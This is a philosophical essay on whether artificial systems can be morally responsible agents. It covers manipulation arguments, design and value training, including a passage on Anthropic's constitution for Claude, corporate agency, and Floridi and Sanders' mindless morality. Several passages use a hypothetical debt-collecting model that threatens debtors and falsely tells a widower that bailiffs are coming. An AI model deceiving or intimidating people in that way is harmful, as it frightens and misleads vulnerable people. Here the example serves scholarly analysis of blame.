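Children usually learn to take responsibility through ordinary moral education. When a boy breaks his sister's toy and his parents are angry with him, he learns that he can make things happen and that people will blame him for them. He doesn't have to take responsibility again for every new decision, as long as each comes from the same kind of mechanism. Plum has presumably taken responsibility for his ordinary deliberation, but not for deliberation that neuroscientists produce by stimulating his brain. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom reports that Fischer uses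 the ownership condition to excuse Plum in the case with the button, but not in the case where he is programmed only at the start of his life.

On this view, having designers doesn't disqualify a machine, but it must have evidence for seeing itself as the source of its behaviour. If the lender simply trained the debt collector to write "I take full responsibility for my messages", the model's view of itself wouldn't rest on its evidence. If it read the replies, saw that its threats had frightened people, and concluded that it had caused their fear, its view would have a proper basis.

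An artificial system would have more trouble than a boy in concluding that it was a fair target of resentment. The boy can rely on a long-standing practice of blaming people for what they do, but there is no settled practice of blaming machines, and whether blaming them would be fair is the point in dispute. Requiring responsible agents to see themselves as fair targets also has a strange consequence for people. A philosopher who sincerely believes that nobody ever deserves blame doesn't see himself as a fair target, so he would seem to escape responsibility just by holding that belief.

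### A designer who controls the result

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias excuse Ernie and blame Bernie. They think the difference is that Diana, not Ernie, is the causal source of Ernie's actions. *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) explains that the causal source of an action is the cause with the strongest link to it.

One cause has a stronger link to a result than another if and only if it is both more reliable and more stable. Reliability is how well changes in the cause predict changes in the result when everything else stays the same. An expert sharpshooter's choice of target is a reliable cause of where the bullet goes, but a novice's isn't, even if the novice happens to hit the bullseye. Stability is how well the link survives changes in the circumstances. If no medical help is nearby, a shot in the leg and a shot in the heart may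 both kill. But a passing doctor might save only the person shot in the leg, so the link between the shot in the heart and death is more stable.

Diana's decision is very strongly linked to Ernie's action because, if circumstances had been different, she would have designed him differently and still got what she wanted. Nothing in Bernie's distant past was adjusting to circumstances in this way, so the causal source of his action lies in him. People's everyday judgements seem to follow a similar pattern. Dylan Murray, Tania Lombrozo and others have found that people hold a manipulator more responsible for someone else's act if she intended it than if she caused it unintentionally.

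The theory has trouble when one cause is more reliable and another is more stable. In an example from Hannah Tierney and David Glick, a mafia boss hires an assassin, who poisons the victim's dinner on Thursday. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause because it determines the method and the day, but the boss's decision is more stable because he could have hired someone else if the assassin had failed. Neither decision is stronger on both measures, so neither is the causal source, and the theory seems to imply that nobody is fully responsible for the murder. Deery and Nahmias also have to hold Natalie responsible, since a storm doesn't control anything.

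Suppose the debt-collecting model falsely tells a widower that bailiffs will arrive in the morning. If the lender trained it only to recover as much money as possible and never thought of this lie, the model's decision is a better predictor of the message than the lender's decision. But if the lender kept adjusting the model until it told this lie to every widower who owed the lender money, the lender would look much more like Diana.

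Deery and Nahmias add in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that determinism doesn't imply that anyone could predict everything, at least in a world with laws like ours. Diana may therefore be impossible. Developers lack her knowledge, as parents do, but unlike parents they can test copies of a model on thousands of cases before they release it. If the lender had seen the model lie to a simulated widower and released it anyway, the lender would have known roughly what to expect.

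### What designers would have to do

In his 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen argued that designed systems generally can't be responsible because they aren't autonomous. He allowed that some special kinds of design might avoid the problem, but thought letting artificial agents evolve was the most promising route. He is more optimistic in *Designing responsible agents* (2025), where he argues, against Hakli and Mäkelä, that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, because each reply to the stories about design leaves room for them. How hard it would be to build such an agent depends on which reply is right.

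The replies themselves suggest what designers would have to do:

| Reply | Plum with the button | Ernie | Constraint on designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origins don't matter | Not excused | Not excused | Build the right present capacities |
| No bypassing | Excused | Not excused | Don't overwrite values that the machine can already assess, and let it shed the ones it started with |
| Ownership | Excused | Not excused | Let it learn from evidence that it is a source of actions and a fair target of blame |
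| Causal source | Excused | Excused, at least in part | Don't control its particular actions |

The bypassing condition is the most awkward one for developers because it often conflicts with safety. A lender that had taught its model never to threaten anyone would want this value to survive a clever debtor's arguments. But Mele is suspicious of values that an agent can't shed. Developers could avoid the conflict if they knew how to make the value hard to shed for bad reasons but possible to shed for good ones.

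Courtenage reaches a less hopeful conclusion than Gudmunsen. He thinks design normally amounts to covert manipulation, since its purpose is to make sure a machine serves its makers' goals, and a design that didn't steer the machine at all would be useless to them. But he allows that a design might be weak enough to leave the machine responsible. He imagines a robot with the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, which has to learn how to do this from people who seem happy. He suggests that there could be a threshold below which a designer's influence no longer excuses the machine, much as people can be free despite the influence of parents and teachers, but he doesn't say where that threshold is.

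Generality is a poor measure of weakness, though. "Recover as much money as possible, by any means" is a very general instruction that lets the debt-collecting model choose its own methods, but it could also leave the model unable to care about anything except money. A model that started with the narrow goal of collecting one man's debt, but could drop that goal on learning that he had already paid, would be freer in the way that matters to Mele. Courtenage's exception fits Deery and Nahmias's theory better, because a designer who specifies only a general goal has less control over particular actions.

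### Asking Claude to agree

Some developers want more than obedience from their systems. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. Anthropic trains Claude on the document, gives reasons for most of what it asks, and hopes that Claude will come to recognise the values as its own. Anthropic also acknowledges that this training affects whether Claude agrees with the document, so it doesn't treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that the document is right.

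Beth's case justifies this caution. She endorses her new life after critical reflection, but the brainwashers changed the values she reflects with, so she was bound to approve. If training gave Claude both its values and the standards by which it assesses them, its approval shows that the two are consistent. That consistency matters, because a model whose values conflicted with its own standards might behave erratically, but it doesn't show that the values are authentic in Mele's sense.

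Anthropic gives reasons, as the dean did before he turned to brainwashing, but this may not help, because training can change a model's weights whether or not the model finds the reasons convincing. If the dean had given Beth an excellent essay in praise of hard work while the brainwashers were operating on her, she would have agreed with it, but she would have agreed just as readily with a bad one. Researchers could check for this by training another copy of a model on the same values with weak arguments for them. If that copy endorsed the values just as firmly, the good arguments probably had little effect.

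Disagreement would be more informative. If Claude objected to part of the constitution despite being trained to agree with it, and gave a reason its developers hadn't anticipated, it would be doing more than repeating what training had instilled. Anthropic says that it wants to hear about such disagreements and might change its approach in response. But the constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping to create mass-casualty weapons, which Claude is supposed to respect even if it can't answer an argument against them. If training works as intended, Claude's commitment to them will be practically unsheddable.

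A value that an agent can't give up may still be its own. Pat can't give up his devotion to his children, and it is still his own, but he made himself that way. Anthropic asks existing Claude models to comment on the constitution, which gives them some influence over the values it describes. But the training that follows shapes a later model, which had no say in the matter. Unless the two models are the same agent, this is more like a father deciding how to bring up his son than like Pat reforming himself.

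## The comparison with corporations

A lender that trains a model to collect debts had designers too. Its founders gave it the goal of making money before it had any means of assessing that goal. People still blame lenders for how they treat debtors, and often they mean the company as well as its managers. If its origins don't excuse the company, perhaps they don't excuse the model either. Some philosophers defend machine responsibility with a parity argument:

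1. Some organised groups are responsible agents in their own right, over and above their members.
2. These groups meet the conditions for responsibility through their structure and procedures.
3. A machine could have an equivalent structure and equivalent procedures.
4. So a machine could be a responsible agent.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List suggests that a company is already a kind of artificial intelligence, one made up of people instead of computer hardware. If so, anyone who accepts corporate responsibility has already accepted a case of AI responsibility.

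Disasters make the first premise attractive. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. List (2019) recounts in *Group Responsibility* that an inquiry found the operating company sloppy from top to bottom, yet the law held no individual responsible in proportion to the harm. Philip Pettit, who developed a theory of group agency with List, uses the case to argue that companies themselves should be held responsible.

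But as List points out, a shortage of people to blame doesn't show that the company is to blame. If pedestrians happen to converge and cause a stampede through nobody's fault, there may be no responsibility to assign. A ferry company is a better candidate for blame than a crowd only if it has its own beliefs and goals, can make moral judgements and act on them, and has enough information and control.

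### Three directors and a storm

The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of a group's beliefs is only a way of describing its members' beliefs. List and Pettit answer him with the discursive dilemma.

Suppose three directors of a ferry company have to decide whether to cancel tonight's crossing. The company's policy is to cancel if and only if a storm will arrive before the ship docks (P) and the ship is unsafe in such a storm (Q). With C for "cancel", the policy is

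C ↔ (P ∧ Q).

| | Storm will arrive (P) | Ship is unsafe in it (Q) | Cancel (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director applies the policy correctly, but a majority accepts P, a majority accepts Q, and a majority rejects C. The policy forbids that combination, so a company that adopted the majority's view on every question would contradict itself.

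The directors could avoid this by voting only on whether to cancel. The ferry would then sail, but the directors would have no agreed reason for sailing, since Ben thinks the ship can cope and Carla thinks the storm won't come. Or they could vote on P and Q and let the policy determine whether to cancel, which List calls the premise-based procedure. The company would then cancel, although two of its three directors favour sailing.

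With three premises, a group can reach a conclusion that all its members reject. In List's example, a court must find a defendant liable if he did a certain act, a contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each of the three judges rejects a different claim, so they all think he isn't liable. But a majority accepts each claim, so the court finds him liable under the premise-based procedure.

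*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) reports that List and Pettit proved a general result that the dilemma illustrates. Suppose a procedure accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, counts the members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, based only on the votes on that question. No such procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers to logically connected questions like the directors'. A group that wants consistency has to let some of its views differ from the votes on them.

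This may not give the company a mind of its own. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, which tested the dilemma empirically, argues that the dilemma reveals no gap between a group's attitudes and its members'. On this view, the dilemma shows that people expect more consistency from an individual than majority voting can deliver, which is a lesson about designing institutions.

The objection has some force, because drawing verdicts from a hat would also produce results that no director believed, and nobody would say the hat had beliefs. A functionalist needs to look at what happens after the vote. If everyone ignores the verdict by the next morning, the company has not formed a belief. But if the company orders repairs, warns its captains and starts its next meeting from the assumption that the ship is unsafe in storms, then the verdict functions as a belief, and even Ben has to plan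 around it.

### From the boardroom to the machine

Peter French argued that companies are agents because they have an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who decides what and policies on how to decide. If a manager at a ferry company cancels a crossing through this structure, the company has cancelled it, but if he chains up the ship because he has quarrelled with the captain, only he has acted.

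Kendy Hess holds that a company's structure contains a coherent set of commitments about how the world is and what matters, and that these reliably guide what it does. *Collective Agents as Moral Actors* (Hormio 2024) describes Hess's idea of "distributed decision making", in which employees each make a small, sensible change to a plan and together alter the company's commitments. For example, one ferry manager might shorten the time for loading and another might move a safety check to after departure. The company would now put punctuality before safety, though nobody had decided this. This is good evidence that a company's commitments can differ from its members', but it is a problem for the claim that the company is in control, since the company drifted into its new policy.

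Suppose the company hands its decisions about crossings to a program, the scheduler. Each feature of a company that French, Hess, and List and Pettit point to has a possible counterpart in the program.

| Condition | The company | The scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Records and forecasts represent how things are; plans and budgets set goals | Some internal states represent the weather and the ship; others favour safe, punctual crossings |
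| Knowledge | Safety reports, and policies that define harm | Sensor data, and a programmed or learned way of recognising harm |
| Control | Directors compare options and vote, and staff carry out the result | The program generates options, ranks them, and cancels or confirms the crossing |

List also requires the capacity for moral judgement. Many companies have ethics committees and compliance departments. Pettit calls such a company "conversable" if outsiders can challenge it with reasons and get reasons in reply. For machines, List suggests either written moral constraints, which are easier to verify, or training on examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgement better.

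List didn't claim in 2021 that conversable machines existed. A language model can now discuss a cancelled crossing with an angry passenger for as long as she likes. But conversability also requires that a good objection be able to change what happens, and many ethics committees wouldn't meet that requirement either.

The claim that a machine could have an equivalent structure is most persuasive if the company replaces its directors with models one at a time. One model takes over Anna's vote on P and Q, another takes over Ben's, and a third takes over Carla's. The policy, the voting rule and the consequences of each verdict stay the same. If structure and procedure made the old board's decisions the acts of a responsible agent, they should do the same for the new board's. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what the company lost when it replaced its human directors.

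### What human members add

The comparison between corporations and artificial systems may leave out consciousness. Semler argues that moral agency doesn't require experience, and companies seem to support her view, since nobody supposes that a company itself feels anything. But a company's members do have feelings, and the philosopher Stephanie Collins holds that a responsible agent needs a felt awareness that it is doing wrong. On her view, an organised group can be responsible because its members can supply that awareness, whereas a robot has none.

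This would explain the difference between the two boards, but it seems to excuse companies in the cases where people most want to blame them. When a company has drifted into neglecting safety through a series of small changes, there may be no member who thinks "we are doing wrong". Members can realise it later and feel ashamed on the company's behalf, sometimes for things done when they weren't there. Hormio notes that the University of Oxford shares no members with the University of Oxford of 1478, but that an apology from it for something it did then would still make sense to people.

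On Sparrow's account, companies are also hard to punish, because they can't suffer. Courts still fine them and restrict what they may do. A defender of machine responsibility can cite this as an example of punishing something that can't suffer, though a critic will reply that the fine hurts the shareholders.

Courtenage's view of design as manipulation seems to excuse companies as well, but in 2023 he argued that membership saves corporate responsibility, though not machine responsibility:

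1. Founders design a company to serve their goals, so its design manipulates it, as a machine's design does.
2. Manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total.
3. A company's will depends on the wills of its members, which its founders didn't design, so the manipulation is only partial.
4. A machine has no human members, so its design determines its will completely.
5. So a company can be responsible, but a machine can't.

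Directors can, for instance, rewrite a company's articles because they have come to care about the environment. Courtenage thinks a company is free because free people are parts of it, and that its power to revise its goals results from this freedom. Developers can rewrite a machine's goals too, but they and the users are outside the machine, so on this view the rewriting doesn't make it free.

List accepts that people make up a company but only cause a machine to exist and to behave as it does. He concludes instead that a machine can be more clearly a separate agent than a company is. Similarly, an adult child is a separate person even though parents help to make their children who they are.

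Courtenage's second premise is doubtful. The brainwashers who changed Beth's priorities didn't alter her talent or her ability to reason, so if only total manipulation excuses a person, she has no excuse. He could reply that manipulation excuses an action if it controls the values behind that action. But a premise-based procedure can commit a company to a verdict that every member rejects, as in List's court, and it is hard to see how the members' own values made that verdict free. The best answer is that the members could have overruled the verdict.

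### Dependence on members

Hakli and Mäkelä start from the same dependence and conclude that groups aren't responsible. People create a group for their own purposes, which become the core of its values, and they design how it reflects and decides. Even the gap that the discursive dilemma reveals between the group's judgments and its members' is part of their design, because they have good reason to want a group that is more consistent than majority votes would make it. The group can also act only through its members' intentional actions, and each member controls her own part. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore think it would be unfair to hold the group itself responsible. In *Collective Responsibility*, Mäkelä (2013) concludes that only human beings are moral agents, and that responsibility for what groups do belongs to people, individually or together.

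The argument is most convincing for a small group whose founders still run it. In an old ferry company, the people who chose its purpose may be dead, the directors have inherited its procedures, and the deckhand who casts off has no control over the timetable. "The members" who control the company's values are not the same people as "the members" who carry out its decisions. List allows that individuals are responsible as far as they knowingly and willingly carry out, authorise or design what a group does, but he sees no reason why their shares of responsibility should always add up to the whole.

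He also compares a corporation's members to parts of a body. If some other agent did the work of your cerebellum, he says, your actions would still be yours. That is probably right, but if the agent understood that you were about to murder someone and went along with it, it would be to blame as well. So the comparison lets us blame a company without excusing its directors.

Hakli and Mäkelä admit that their argument doesn't fully apply to robots because robots, unlike groups, can come to act without continuous human control. So they need their separate argument about engineered values.

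They also raise a problem for Courtenage. If a company is free only because its members are, one can ask why the responsibility isn't theirs too. If the company's will is its own because its procedures form it, a machine could copy the procedures. Courtenage can answer that a responsible company needs both procedures that make a decision the company's and members who make it free. This position is consistent but gives strange results for a mixed board. Suppose Carla is the only human director left, and the two models outvote her every night. It would be odd if her presence made the board's decisions free when she never affects them. If she must have some influence, Courtenage needs to say how much.

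Some philosophers think the machines in such a group could be partly responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, reply that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either. On their view, adding Carla to the board doesn't make the models even partly responsible.

### Rejecting corporate moral agency

If companies are never moral agents, the parity argument gives no support to machine responsibility. Machines might still be capable of responsibility, depending on why companies aren't.

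Haksar (1998), in *Collectives and moral agency*, says that even God couldn't send the International Monetary Fund to hell, because a collective can't deserve to suffer. This reason also excludes an unfeeling machine, but not one that could suffer. Hakli and Mäkelä's point about dependence on members counts against companies but not machines. Quinton's view doesn't transfer easily to machines either. If talk of a company's beliefs is shorthand for its members' beliefs, talk of the scheduler's beliefs would have to be shorthand for somebody else's, and perhaps nobody else has any beliefs about tonight's crossing.

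Hormio offers a way to blame companies without calling them moral agents. She calls them "moral actors", meaning agents that can hold and express moral positions of their own. Her example is Atlantis, an imaginary online retailer whose warehouse workers suffer serious back injuries. Each board member might care about safety, but when each votes for two areas of investment, too few choose safety. The company's conduct expresses the position that fast deliveries matter more than its workers' health, and the workers can fairly blame the company for it. Hormio thinks moral agency requires the ability to grasp new moral considerations, and she denies that Atlantis itself can do this, but she holds that it can be fully responsible.

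Hormio suggests that AI might become a moral actor as it grows more sophisticated. A scheduler that regularly risked the crew's lives to keep to the timetable would seem to express a position much like Atlantis's. But Hormio bases corporate responsibility on the moral agency of a company's members, who can notice the injuries and object, and a scheduler has no members. To treat it as fully responsible, she would have to find another basis for its responsibility or show that it doesn't need one.

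A company can be required to pay for the harm it causes even if it isn't a moral agent, since legal liability doesn't require blame. Liability without blame can also cover harm caused by machines. Where a system can't be a responsible agent, List suggests strict liability, under which its owners or operators would have to compensate victims even if they had done nothing wrong.

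## Moral agency without a mind

Strict liability would compensate a machine's victims without settling whether the machine was a moral agent. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that a machine can be a moral agent even if nobody could fairly blame it. Their "mind-less morality" doesn't require moral agents to have free will, mental states or responsibility. They use "moral agent" in a less demanding sense than most of their critics, to mean roughly a source of moral good or evil.

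### Levels of abstraction

Suppose we overhear three people discussing something we can't see. They are probably all talking about the same car, but each describes it by different features. A collector says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. A mechanic says the engine isn't the original and the leather is worn. An economist says it holds its value but the spare parts are expensive.

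Floridi and Sanders call such a feature an observable, which they define as a variable with a specified range of values and a statement of what it stands for, such as the number of previous owners. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. One level is lower than another if it includes all of the other's observables and more.

Floridi and Sanders think we should fix the level of abstraction before we ask whether something is an agent. Alan Turing did the same for intelligence when he specified that the judge would talk to the machine only through a computer interface. Some levels are more informative or explain more than others, so not every description is equally good.

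### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

At any given level, a system has states and rules for moving between them. Floridi and Sanders count it as an agent if it has three properties at that level:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without directly responding to its environment.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

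This kind of autonomy is far weaker than Kant's. A clock has it, since its hands move without anyone touching them.

Their most detailed example is Menace, a machine developed by Donald Michie that learns to play noughts and crosses. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position on the board, containing coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator makes Menace's move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads for the moves it made, and if it draws or wins, adds more of them. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

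An observer can see Menace learn only by watching a long series of games. An observer who also looks inside the boxes will see that Menace always follows the same rule, drawing a bead at random from the right box, and that only the contents of the boxes change. The table compares Menace with some of Floridi and Sanders' other examples, including SmartPaint, whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure under it.

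| System | What we observe | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30 seconds of video | No | No | No |
| Hospital thermostat | Temperature, patients' condition, heater | Yes | No | No |
| SmartPaint | Its electrical properties | No | Yes | No |
| SmartPaint | Its electrical properties and the vibrations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Menace | One game | Yes | Yes | No |
| Menace | Many games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
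| Menace | Many games and the boxes | Yes | Yes | No |

### The test for a moral agent

Floridi and Sanders call an action "morally qualifiable" if and only if it can bring about moral good or evil. They count an agent as a moral agent if and only if it can perform such actions.

Floridi and Sanders imagine watching two agents, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Both respond to patients, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures after successes and failures. H kills a patient, and W cures one. One agent is a human being and the other is a machine, but the camera doesn't show which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that if we can't tell the human from the machine at this level of detail, we should count both as moral agents.

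A camera also can't distinguish a nurse who murders a patient from one who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled it, but the difference is clearly important. Floridi and Sanders would agree, but they would say the difference affects only whether the nurse is responsible. Their argument therefore depends on separating moral agency from responsibility.

### Good and evil as a threshold

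To judge an agent's conduct, they use a threshold function, f, which turns the values of the observables into a single value. The agent is morally good if this value never exceeds an agreed tolerance, τ:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ τ at all times,

where x₁ to xₙ are the observables. It is morally evil if some action breaks the limit. For the hospital thermostat, f could be the distance between the patients' actual well-being and their desired well-being. For an email filter that learns its user's preferences, it could be the percentage of messages that the filter sorts wrongly. People choose the tolerance by making an ethical judgement.

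Suppose a clinic checks its filter every week and tolerates an error rate of 2%. This week the filter sorted 1,000 messages and got 15 wrong. Twenty of the messages were urgent and from patients, and the filter put five of these in the junk folder. The other ten mistakes were among the remaining 980 messages.

| What the clinic observes | Threshold function | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each message was sorted correctly | Overall error rate | 15/1,000 = 1.5% | Good |
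| The same, plus whether it was urgent | Higher of the error rates for urgent and other messages | 5/20 = 25% | Evil |
| The same, plus the filter's code | None applies | None | Not an agent |

The filter behaves the same way in every row. If the clinic observes which messages are urgent, it can define a stricter function, but it still has to decide that losing a patient's message is worse than letting in an advertisement. Once the code is visible, the filter's learning looks like a fixed procedure for updating stored numbers. The filter then no longer counts as adaptable, just as Menace doesn't when we look in the boxes, so it is neither good nor evil.

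One of Floridi and Sanders' own examples shows how little the formula has to do with morality, because they class as unethical what most people would just call a bad product. They imagine a computer game in which a program like Menace plays against the customer. If the program still loses after a set number of practice games, they class its behaviour as unethical, because customers would win too easily and the game might not sell.

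### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders hold that an agent is accountable for something morally good or bad if it is the source of it, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. Oedipus, they say, was accountable but not responsible for killing his father and marrying his mother, which he had tried to avoid. Floridi restates the theory in *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, where he also counts a search-and-rescue dog as a moral agent. The dog saves lives, although the search is only a game to it.

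Punishing an agent that is accountable but blameless makes no sense, though people can still act against it. Floridi and Sanders propose a scale of censure for artificial agents: in order of severity, monitoring and modifying the agent, disconnecting it from the network, and deleting it without a backup. Anti-virus programs already treat infected files similarly. Floridi compares modifying a harmful agent to raising a river's banks to prevent a flood, which doesn't punish the river. The comparison is awkward for him, because people can raise the banks without regarding the river as a moral agent.

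But he thinks the wider definition has a practical advantage. Large teams build software, often from parts that other people wrote, and adaptive programs keep changing after release. Investigators could identify the program as the source of the harm and deal with it directly, instead of searching indefinitely for a person to blame.

### The objections they anticipate

Floridi and Sanders reply to the possible objection that artificial agents have no goals. They argue that engineers often build systems that pursue goals, so we could add goals to the observables, and both H and W would still pass.

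The objection about intentions is that a moral agent must intend its actions and be aware of them. "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" answers that nobody can observe intentions directly, and that we need to know about them only when we ask whether an agent is responsible. The first answer is weak, because moral agency could require intentions even if they are hard to detect. The second again relies on separating agency from responsibility.

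Floridi and Sanders reject the objection that artificial agents aren't free. They reply that these agents are non-deterministic and could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. But Menace is non-deterministic only because somebody draws beads at random, which gives it no control over its moves, and to say that it could have chosen differently assumes that it chooses at all. Floridi and Sanders would do better to say that their kind of moral agent doesn't need freedom.

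Floridi and Sanders take the objection about responsibility most seriously. They agree that it would be ridiculous to blame a program, but deny that moral evaluation is always about responsibility. They point out that parents tell a toddler that hitting is wrong long before the toddler is responsible for hitting anyone. A critic can reply that parents do this partly because the toddler will one day be responsible. That isn't true of their other example, a rescue dog, but it is unclear that people are judging a dog morally when they praise it for finding a lost child.

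### Who chooses the level?

The clinic can see only what its filter does, but the company that made the filter can read the code. On Floridi and Sanders' account, the filter may therefore be a moral agent from the clinic's point of view but not from the company's. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2008) uses this difference between the user's and the designer's views to criticise the theory.

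They picture an artificial agent as controlled by a table. If the agent can't modify its table, they argue, it differs from a human being when seen from the designer's view, so it isn't a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They then consider an agent that can modify its whole table, and that learns and has intentions in a sense suited to machines. They say its designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the agent meets Floridi and Sanders' conditions.

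Floridi and Sanders can accept the point about responsibility, because holding the filter accountable for the lost messages doesn't excuse the company. It is harder for them to accept that an unmodifiable table rules out moral agency, because that claim gives the designer's view priority over the user's. Grodzinsky and colleagues need a reason for this priority, and it can't just be that the designer sees more. A neuroscientist who could see every detail of a person's brain might also find only fixed rules for updating its state, but the person would still be a moral agent.

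Deborah Johnson, who used the landmine example to argue that computers never act alone, made a related criticism with Keith Miller in 2008. They argued that choosing a level of abstraction can't settle whether computers are moral agents, and that some choices are dangerous because they hide the people who make and use the machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, quote Johnson and Miller's demand that responsibility remain "tethered to humans". In the clinic's case, the filter's maker would benefit from a level of abstraction that showed only the messages and how the filter sorted them. A lower level might also show that the company had never tested the filter on urgent messages.

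Floridi answers that people can rank levels by how well they serve a purpose. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) argues that there are no natural levels, and that the one Floridi and Sanders use for moral agents is too artificial and too simple to capture morality. If there is no natural level, the choice of level depends heavily on the purpose. The clinic needs to know only what each program did to decide which one to switch off, but deciding who owes the patients an apology also requires knowing who chose the filter and what they knew about it.

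### Tornadoes and bacteria

Véliz points out that tornadoes also operate without human help, yet they aren't agents, let alone moral ones. This is a good reason not to treat operating without human help as evidence of moral agency. But Floridi and Sanders, who designed their criteria to exclude things like earthquakes, also require adaptability, and tornadoes don't learn from experience.

Bacteria are a harder case for Floridi and Sanders. A population of bacteria in a hospital interacts with patients, changes without outside prompting, becomes resistant to the antibiotics used against it, and kills people. At a suitable level of abstraction, it seems to meet all three criteria and the moral test as well, yet hardly anyone would call it a moral agent. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Evil*, describes the traditional distinction between moral evil, which humans produce, such as torture, and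 natural evil, such as disease. It argues that harm by autonomous programs fits neither category neatly. But if a program's adaptability means that the harm it does is not natural evil, the same should be true of an infection.

Véliz also denies that something can be accountable without being responsible, and she thinks algorithms can't be responsible because they feel nothing. In her view, calling someone the moral agent behind an act already treats her as a fitting target of praise or blame. Most philosophers use "moral agent" this way, but Floridi and Sanders propose a different use, so she can't refute them by appealing to the usual meaning.

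### A dispute about a word?

Floridi and Sanders and their critics could agree on everything that happened at the clinic, including that the filter hid five urgent messages. They could also agree that nobody should resent the filter and that somebody should fix it. They would still disagree about whether to call it a moral agent, but this part of the dispute is about wording. Brey (2014) calls the parts of a network that have moral implications "moral factors", as an alternative to attributing moral agency to artefacts.

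*Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* objects that theories like Floridi and Sanders' give agency and responsibility a narrower meaning without explaining why anyone should accept it. Floridi does give a reason, that investigators could stop looking for someone to blame. But they could also do that by calling the filter the source of the harm rather than a moral agent. Adaptability may be worth singling out, because an adaptive filter that passed every test on Monday may need testing again on Friday. That is a reason to monitor adaptive systems closely whether or not they are moral agents.

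The choice of word also matters in practice if, as Véliz fears, it helps the people behind an algorithm escape blame. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost when a government office uses AI systems whose moral status is in dispute. They think these sinks result from how people design the technology and the office, so better design can prevent them. They recommend keeping clear lines of human accountability and ensuring staff can check whether the systems are working correctly.

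### Changing the question

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) argue that the debate has become confused and of little practical use. One side requires rationality, free will and consciousness for moral agency, while the other, led by Floridi and Sanders, requires only certain kinds of behaviour. The two sides often mean different things by "moral agent", so they may not be contradicting each other. Behdadi and Munthe want philosophers to ask how far artificial systems should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding one another responsible, instead of asking what the conditions for moral agency are and whether machines meet them.

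The answer would depend on factors such as how valuable the machine's work is, what harm it could do, and how its presence would affect relations between people. Behdadi and Munthe mention Nyholm's idea that machines could share agency and responsibility with the people they work with, and John Sullins' suggestion that we treat them like trained dogs. They think the way we give children more responsibility as they grow up might be a better model for very advanced machines.

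Their approach also covers the responsibility gap. If the clinic's filter isn't the kind of thing anyone can blame, and its makers couldn't have predicted what it would learn, perhaps nobody is responsible for the lost messages. Some philosophers suggest that designers, users and investors could agree to take responsibility for what a machine does. If they refuse, the gap remains, and Behdadi and Munthe ask whether a state or regulator should assign each of them a share.

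They acknowledge what they call a demarcation problem. Any rule strict enough to exclude machines from these practices may also exclude some human beings who belong in them, and a rule that includes all those people may also include some machines. They suggest that, when in doubt, we should err on the side of treating too many things as moral agents. This is risky if Véliz is right, because wrongly blaming a machine may help a guilty person escape notice.

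Véliz objects to the whole proposal. She says people ask whether AI systems are moral agents because the answer matters in practice. If the systems aren't moral agents, somebody else has to take responsibility for what they do. If they are, we should presumably sue them when they break the law, send them to jail and recognise their rights.

Behdadi and Munthe say that ideas about consciousness, rationality and independence can still help us decide which practices should include machines. But if it is unfair to blame something that couldn't have understood what it was doing, anyone deciding whether to blame a machine still has to find out what it can understand. Their approach does have an advantage, because different practices may have different conditions. The clinic can correct its filter without knowing whether the filter understands anything. It would need to know much more before asking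 the filter to justify its decisions, and more again before resenting it.

### Should anyone build them?

An email filter that learns is already a moral agent by Floridi and Sanders' criteria, so the debate about whether to build artificial moral agents must concern a more demanding kind of agent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the term for robots that reason about moral situations without real-time human input, in ways that go beyond safety. They examine the reasons engineers and philosophers have given for building such robots and reject them all.

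One reason given for building robots that can reason morally is that they are inevitable, because machines increasingly work where lives are at stake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can be in a morally serious situation without having a moral role. For example, an AI system called Corti listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack, but the operator makes the decisions. Another reason given is that moral reasoning would stop robots from hurting people. But manufacturers can make dangerous machines safer without it, as they do by fitting guards over lawn mower blades.

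Some engineers argue that complex robots will need moral judgement because nobody can predict what they will do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people can restrict where such machines operate. Nobody could predict the moves of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, but this was harmless because it only played Go. They also think it is inconsistent to expect a machine to be unpredictable and the public to trust it. They add that relying on machines for moral reasoning might make us worse at it, even if the machines became better at it than we are.

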